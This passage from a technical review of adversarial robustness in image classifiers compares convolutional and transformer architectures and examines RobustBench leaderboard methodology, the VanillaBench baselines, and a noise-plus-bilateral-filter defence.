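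With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a convolutional network came first on all six datasets. The best configuration overall was ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned with TRADES. On average, TRADES did better than ordinary adversarial training, and its advantage grew with network size. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference to attention-based ones.

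The study tests whether differences like these are significant, but it doesn't divide the variation among architecture, pre-training and loss. Its published scores allow a rough division for ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which both appear with the same five kinds of pre-training. The table averages accuracy over the six datasets and five tests. (The leads come from unrounded scores.)

| Pre-training | ViT-B, TRADES (%) | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES (%) | Lead of ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | Lead of ConvNeXt-B, ordinary loss |
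|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (the usual ImageNet) | 41.7 | 54.7 | +13.1 | +10.3 |
| ImageNet-22k | 30.7 | 66.0 | +35.3 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 25.9 | 56.7 | +30.8 | +25.4 |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 42.8 | 64.7 | +21.9 | +22.9 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet-1k | 30.9 | 55.4 | +24.5 | +20.1 |

Across these 20 scores, architecture accounts for about 77% of the variation, the loss for 8%, pre-training for 6%, and the interaction between architecture and pre-training for another 6%. The average effect of pre-training is small partly because it can move the two networks' scores in opposite directions. Switching pre-training from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k raised ConvNeXt-B's score by 11 points and lowered ViT-B's by 11.

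The large share for architecture doesn't show that convolutional networks beat transformers in general. Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, averaged 60.2% with TRADES after pre-training on ImageNet-22k and then 1k. The convolutional ConvNeXt-B averaged 56.7% with the same pre-training, although the two are almost level on a score based on ranks. ConvNeXt-B also had more chances to take first place, because the study includes seven pre-trained versions of it and only one of Swin-B.

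Some of the searches also seem to have failed. ViT-S, pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, averaged 9.1% with ordinary adversarial training and 30.5% with TRADES. DeiT-tiny averaged 37.6% with TRADES, well above the 22.9% of the larger DeiT-small. A short search can leave one family with poor settings even with separate tuning, and the clearest failures include several transformers.

The fine-tuning method also changes the ranking. When the researchers trained only the final layer, an adversarially pre-trained DeiT-small took the first two places by rank score. With five epochs of full fine-tuning, adversarially pre-trained convolutional networks took the top four places. With 50 epochs, no adversarially pre-trained network ranked above ninth.

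### The transformers that beat wide residual networks on CIFAR-10

Wu, Song and colleagues did not pre-train their transformers. Their ViT-B/2 scored slightly higher than Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 after the same 2,000 epochs with the same generated images, but architecture was not the only difference between the two.

| | ViT-B/2 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Lion | Gradient descent |
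| TRADES weight β | 3 | 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Checkpoint | Last | Best on 1,024 validation images |
| Parameters | 85M | 267M |
| FLOPs | 21.9G | 38.8G |
| AutoAttack (%) | 71.31 | 70.69 |

Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Wu, Song and colleagues varied it and β separately, and one of their transformer runs, which used the wide residual network's values for both, scored 71.07%. That cuts the transformer's lead from 0.62 to 0.38 points, a gap small enough that it could be noise between single runs. On CIFAR-100, the two networks were almost level after 2,000 epochs (42.74% and 42.67%). The evidence supports the narrower claim that the transformer is about as robust with a third of the parameters and little more than half the FLOPs.

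The optimiser probably doesn't explain the result. Lion raised WRN-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%, after the researchers adjusted its learning rate and weight decay to prevent instability. They did not repeat this test on WRN-70-16.

ViT-L/2, which has 302 million parameters, has a clearer lead over WRN-70-16, at 1.48 points after 2,000 epochs. The two models have fairly similar parameter counts, but if FLOPs grow in proportion to parameters among ViTs, ViT-L/2 needs about 78G per image, twice as many as WRN-70-16. ViT-L/2 also uses more compute per image than WRN-94-16, which was trained on as many images as the longest-trained ViT-L/2 but needs only about 50G by the n·k² rule.

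### Pre-training as a confounder

Pre-training can hide or create a large difference between architecture families. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and compared it with a WRN-28-10 that another team had pre-trained on small ImageNet images. The table adds Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, which was not pre-trained.

| Network | Pre-training or extra data | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) |
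|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | None | 39.49 |
| XCiT-S12 | Generated images | 47.88 |
| XCiT-S12 | Adversarial, ImageNet, usual recipe | 54.37 |
| XCiT-S12 | Adversarial, ImageNet, light recipe | 56.14 |
| WRN-28-10 | None | 50.80 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial, ImageNet | 54.92 |

The transformer is 11 points behind the wide residual network without pre-training, and slightly behind or slightly ahead with it, depending on the pre-training recipe. A paper could therefore describe the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning in full and still omit the pre-training recipe, which decides the ranking. Comparing a pre-trained transformer with a wide residual network trained from scratch would be more misleading, because it would show a five-point advantage for the transformer that comes from the extra data.

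The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In RobustART, pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score by about 20 points and ResNet-50's by 1.3, which reversed their ranking. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a similar change of dataset helped ConvNeXt-B and hurt ViT-B.

To isolate the architecture, a researcher should therefore pre-train both networks on the same images, tune the pre-training recipe for each, and repeat the comparison with both networks trained from random weights. If one family can't train well on the small dataset alone, adding generated images to the training data for both makes the comparison fairer. Few labs can afford to repeat pre-training on ImageNet, and most use public checkpoints instead. Labs that do should report each checkpoint's training data, number of epochs, augmentation and any adversarial training, and present the result as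 a comparison of checkpoints.

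## Reading RobustBench as evidence about architecture

Few labs can train dozens of robust networks, so researchers often compare architectures by looking up published scores, usually on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its maintainers test every network the same way, which removes most of the error from weak or unequal attacks. But they set almost no rules for training, so differences in training recipes can still confound a comparison between two entries.

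### What the maintainers fix and what they leave open

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For l-infinity attacks, the bound is 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. On ImageNet, they attack the same 5,000 validation images for every network, but each network may resize and crop them differently.

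They accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general.
- It always gives the same output for the same image, which rules out random noise.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying.

Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. Authors must also have a public paper and share the trained weights, either publicly or only with the maintainers. The maintainers sometimes list a network temporarily without its weights and mark it as unverified.

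Authors choose everything else, including the network's size, the training data and compute, the loss, the schedule, the number of settings tried and the number of runs. The leaderboard has a column for extra data, but it covers only images from outside the dataset. In an early version, a network trained with a million synthetic images counted as having no extra data, and the synthetic images were mentioned only in a footnote. A reader who filters for "no extra data" therefore gets some networks trained on 50,000 images and others trained on many millions.

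### The top of the list

Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's page from about August 2025, lists 75 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. These are the first five.

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Main subject of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | Scaling laws |
| 2 | MeanSparse WRN-94-16 | 93.60 | 73.10 | A change made after training |
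| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 | Scaling laws |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | Architecture |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | Generated images |

The order of networks on RobustBench has probably not changed much since. Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The leaderboard therefore no longer records the best results. The transformer ViT-L/2, which Wu, Song and colleagues trained in 2025, reached 74.97% but is not listed.

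### What the common test catches

The test itself adds very little noise to a model's score. When Croce and colleagues attacked one WRN-28-10 four times with different random seeds, its score had a standard deviation of 0.016 points.

The common test also exposes inflated claims. One published defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for more than ten points of that drop, a sign that the network's gradients were misleading. The maintainers then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

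Because AutoAttack can miss weaknesses, RobustBench has a second column for each network's lowest score under any known attack. The choice of column can change which network comes first. MeanSparse modifies a network after training, and Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on all four lists in the study. The Ecosyste.ms copy has much lower scores for the same networks.

| List | MeanSparse, Bunzel (%) | MeanSparse, Ecosyste.ms (%) | Best network of the same architecture without MeanSparse, Ecosyste.ms (%) |
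|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 87.28 | 84.33 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 62.12 | 58.92 | 59.68 |

Bunzel says he used the AutoAttack scores, so the lower figures probably come from the column for the strongest known attack. MeanSparse leads by 1.6 to 2.4 points on the higher figures and trails by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the lower ones.

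Anyone can download most of the listed networks with two lines of code, then attack two of them again, record which images each one gets right, and run the paired test described earlier.

### Why rank says little about architecture

Many entries share an architecture, so the list itself shows how much the score can vary when the architecture stays the same.

| Architecture | Entries | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
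|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 15 | 54.92 | 67.73 | 61.0 |
| WRN-34-10 | 16 | 44.83 | 62.83 | 55.1 |
| WRN-34-20 | 6 | 53.42 | 58.09 | 55.6 |
| WRN-70-16 | 8 | 57.14 | 70.69 | 63.9 |

The eight WRN-70-16 entries differ by up to 13.55 points, about four times the gain from replacing WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 under a similar recipe.

Averaging the entries for each architecture is no more reliable than comparing single rows. WRN-28-10 entries average almost six points higher than WRN-34-10 entries, although WRN-34-10 has the same width and six more layers. When Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained both with the same recipe, WRN-34-10 was ahead by 0.38 points. The averages differ because most WRN-28-10 entries, unlike most WRN-34-10 entries, used extra or generated images.

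Comparing two distant rows can be even more misleading. A WRN-28-10 from 2023 scores 67.31%, while a WRN-70-16 from 2020, a larger network, scores 57.14%. Both pass the "no extra data" filter because neither used outside images. Wang and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images for 2,400 epochs, while the older network had only the CIFAR-10 training set and 200 epochs. When Wang and colleagues trained both architectures with a million generated images and identical settings, the WRN-70-16 beat the WRN-28-10 by 2.19 points.

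Comparing two rows from the same paper is safer than comparing rows from different papers, but the recipes can still differ. Wang and colleagues' two entries are 3.38 points apart, a larger gap than in their matched comparison. The larger network was trained with 50 million generated images instead of 20 million, smaller batches and 400 fewer epochs.

Researchers have also used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years. They tend to build on recipes that scored well on those images, so part of the apparent progress may not carry over to new images. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on related test sets. This correlation makes large leads more credible, but it can't confirm a lead of half a point. The problem is worse on ImageNet, where the top two networks are 0.12 points apart, a difference of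 six images out of 5,000.

### Checking a closely matched pair

The fourth and fifth entries in the CIFAR-10 list are a much better pair for comparing architectures. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) redesigned WRN-70-16 as RaWRN-70-16, which scored 71.07%, against 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' network. Both networks have about 267 million parameters and were trained with 50 million images from the same kind of diffusion model.

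The redesign changes several parts of the network at once, so comparing the pair can't show which change helped. Peng and colleagues also recommend the SiLU activation, but Wang and colleagues already used it, so it doesn't contribute to the gap.

The training may differ as well. Peng and colleagues probably didn't retrain the baseline, since their figures for its clean and robust accuracy are identical to those Wang and colleagues published. The main text of *Robust Principles* gives the batch size and number of epochs only for the runs with a million generated images, so with 50 million, RaWRN-70-16 may have been trained with different settings from the baseline.

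Those smaller runs show that the two labs' setups differed. With the same batch size and number of epochs, Peng and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 65.02%, and Wang and colleagues' reached 65.54%. For WRN-28-10, the figures were 61.66% and 63.35%. The measured gain therefore depends on which baseline is used.

| Training | Source of the baseline | WRN-70-16 (%) | RaWRN-70-16 (%) | Lead, AutoAttack | Lead, PGD-20 |
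|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Peng and colleagues | 50.19 | 52.13 | +1.94 | +2.75 |
| 1 million generated images | Peng and colleagues | 65.02 | 66.33 | +1.31 | +1.27 |
| 1 million generated images | Wang and colleagues | 65.54 | 66.33 | +0.79 | – |
| 50 million generated images | Wang and colleagues | 70.69 | 71.07 | +0.38 | +1.39 |

If Peng and colleagues' setup also lowered the score by half a point with 50 million images, a retrained baseline would have scored about 70.2%, and the lead would have been about 0.9 points. Using a baseline score taken from another paper can therefore hide part of a real gain or create a false one.

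The lead of 0.38 points amounts to 38 test images and isn't clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues' five runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the larger networks vary as little, the lead is 2.2 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. But five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could be as high as 0.34 points, close to what Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues found without generated images. The lead would then be less than one standard deviation of the difference.

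The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. By McNemar's test, a lead of 38 images is significant only if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 380 of the 10,000. Networks with different designs could easily disagree on more. Both sets of weights are available, so anyone could count the disagreements. This would take roughly 90 V100 hours per network if testing time grows in proportion to FLOPs.

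Changing only the recipe can produce a larger gap. The list has two entries from the same paper for WRN-34-R, the network with the narrow last stage. The version with weight averaging scores 62.54% and the other 61.56%.

Peng and colleagues' paper gives stronger evidence for their design than the leaderboard does. They compared it with standard networks on CIFAR-10 in twelve combinations of size and training recipe, and it had higher accuracy under AutoAttack in all of them. But the size of the lead depended heavily on the recipe. For WRN-28-10, it was 3.51 percentage points with ordinary adversarial training and 0.31 with TRADES.

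On ImageNet, one 2023 paper contributed both a transformer, Swin-L, with 59.56% robust accuracy, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, with 58.48%. The difference of 1.08 points is 54 of the 5,000 images. If the networks disagree on a fifth of the images, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, so Swin-L's lead is not statistically significant.

### VanillaBench and its substitute baselines

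Bunzel used RobustBench to study a related question, how much clean accuracy a network loses through adversarial training. He took 186 robust networks from four lists and subtracted the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from the clean accuracy of each. One of his baselines is an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture as the robust one.

Such a network often has no published score. Of the 184 networks that Bunzel could match, 90 had an exact counterpart, and he paired the other 94 with a related architecture. For WRN-70-16 he used WRN-40-8, which has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% and is about one seventh the size by the n·k² rule.

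The substitution can distort a comparison between architectures. The ordinary WRN-28-10 in Bunzel's data scores 96.0%, more than the substitute for the much larger WRN-70-16. Against these baselines, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 loses 3.56 points of clean accuracy and their WRN-70-16 loses 2.09. The larger network seems to lose 1.47 points less, but 0.66 points of that difference come from its lower baseline.

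On the main CIFAR-10 list, the average loss is 7.59 points with the substitutes and 7.92 without them, and Bunzel sees no sign of systematic bias. On CIFAR-100, the average loss is 17.47 points with the substitutes and 13.96 without them, but only ten networks have an exact counterpart. These ten may differ from the rest in other ways, so the difference between the two averages doesn't isolate the error from the substitutes.

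Bunzel argues that comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training, but the comparison doesn't match the rest of the training recipe. Many of the ordinary networks' scores come from the papers that introduced the architectures, while the robust networks may have been trained with generated images, weight averaging and ten times as many epochs. Two robust networks even beat their matched baselines on clean images, by about 0.4 points each. Bunzel proposes training the missing ordinary networks under a common protocol, which would fix both the missing baselines and the mismatched recipes. The results would still show how much clean accuracy is lost, not which architecture is more robust.

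### A preprocessor that the rules exclude

In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues claimed a near-record result in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*. They put a fixed preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained wide residual network. This step adds random noise to every colour value, with a standard deviation of about 46 on the scale from 0 to 255, then applies a bilateral filter up to 100 times. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those with similar colours, so it smooths out noise but keeps edges.

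A WRN-82-12 scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, against 73.71% for the leaderboard's WRN-94-16. Its reported training compute was about 35% of the larger network's. The true figure may be about 15%, because the network is half the size and was trained on 30% as many images.

RobustBench excludes this defence because its output is random. Standard AutoAttack is also the wrong test, because it computes each gradient from a single draw of the noise, and the next draw may point the attack in another direction. A more suitable version averages the gradients over several draws. The table gives results from both versions, along with published scores for the same networks without the preprocessor.

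| Network | Generated images | Filters in training / in use | Standard AutoAttack (%) | With averaging (%) | Published, no preprocessor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 10 / 50 | 68.56 | 63.68 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 20 / 80 | 69.60 | 67.2 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 20 / 80 | 73.08 | 70.9 | 67.31 |
| WRN-82-12 | 50 million | 20 / 100 | 74.32 | 73.00 | 71.41 |

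In the first row, averaging the gradients lowers the preprocessor's score by nearly five points, leaving it 0.33 points above the published score. Stalder and colleagues report much larger gains for WRN-28-10, partly because they compare it with their own retrained baselines, which reached only 61.60% and 64.40%. They could not explain the shortfall. For WRN-82-12, they took the baseline from Bartoldson and colleagues, who used 150 million generated images. Stalder and colleagues report no repeated runs for any wide residual network.

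The paper on the new defence claims second place under AutoAttack and third place overall. These ranks fit the two columns on RobustBench. Its 74.32% would come second in the first column, behind MeanSparse's 75.28%, and its 73.00% would come third in the second column, behind 73.71% and 73.10%. But the entries in the second column have faced outside attacks, and the new defence has not.

Stalder and colleagues did design an attack of their own, which leaves out the noise and attacks only the filters. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered clean image equals the average output of the preprocessor. That would be true of a linear filter, but the bilateral filter φ is nonlinear, and in general

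$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x+\varepsilon)] \neq \varphi(x)$$

where ε is the noise. The attack therefore aims at a slightly different target. It also took only ten steps, and they used it on the smaller networks but not on WRN-82-12.

They suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent, because the preprocessor's advantage at large perturbations shrank under their own attack. Their smaller networks still did better with the preprocessor, so some of the gain may be real. Before anyone ranks this defence, it needs testing against an attack with many more steps and noise draws, and against adversarial images made for the same network without the preprocessor. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used similar methods to break the randomised defence described earlier.

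### What a better record would cost

The maintainers have already added the column for the strongest known attack, the warning about unreliable tests, the mark for unverified entries and footnotes about unusual training. Most of these improvements make the scores more trustworthy but give little information about how the networks were trained. The lists still have no standard fields for the recipe, training compute or repeated runs. The table lists what could be added.

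| Addition | Cost | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe fields: loss, schedule, epochs, batch size, averaging, activation | Little for new entries; for old ones, someone must read the papers and code | Occasional footnotes |
| Separate counts of outside and generated images | Very little | A column for outside images only |
| Parameters, FLOPs and number of images seen | Little, although tuning and image generation are hard to count | The architecture's name |
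| The result for each test image | About a kilobyte per network; old entries need a new attack | Downloadable weights for most networks |
| A second test set | Another run of AutoAttack per network | A one-off analysis by Croce and colleagues |
| Three training runs per entry | About 8,000 A100 hours for Wang and colleagues' best WRN-70-16 | One score per entry |
| A track with a fixed recipe | About 90 A100 hours per run for WRN-28-10 and 530 for WRN-70-16 | None |

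Publishing the result for each image would bring the most benefit for the effort. Readers could then run the paired test on any two entries, and the maintainers already produce these results whenever they test a network.

Repeated runs are much harder to require. Wang and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, and Rebuffi and colleagues left out confidence intervals for the same reason. Both teams repeated only a WRN-28-10. A strict rule would keep smaller labs off the leaderboard. One compromise would be to ask for three runs of a WRN-28-10-sized version of the network with a million generated images, which take about 270 A100 hours. The spread might differ for the full-size network, but readers would at least have an estimate from the same lab and code.

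A fixed-recipe track would help most with questions about architecture. Every network would train on the same stored images with the same loss, schedule and number of epochs. The chosen recipe could suit some networks better than others, as happened in RobustART, where light augmentation seems to have left a transformer badly trained. Entrants could instead search a small published grid of settings for weight decay and β. Searching nine settings would take about 800 A100 hours for a network the size of WRN-28-10.
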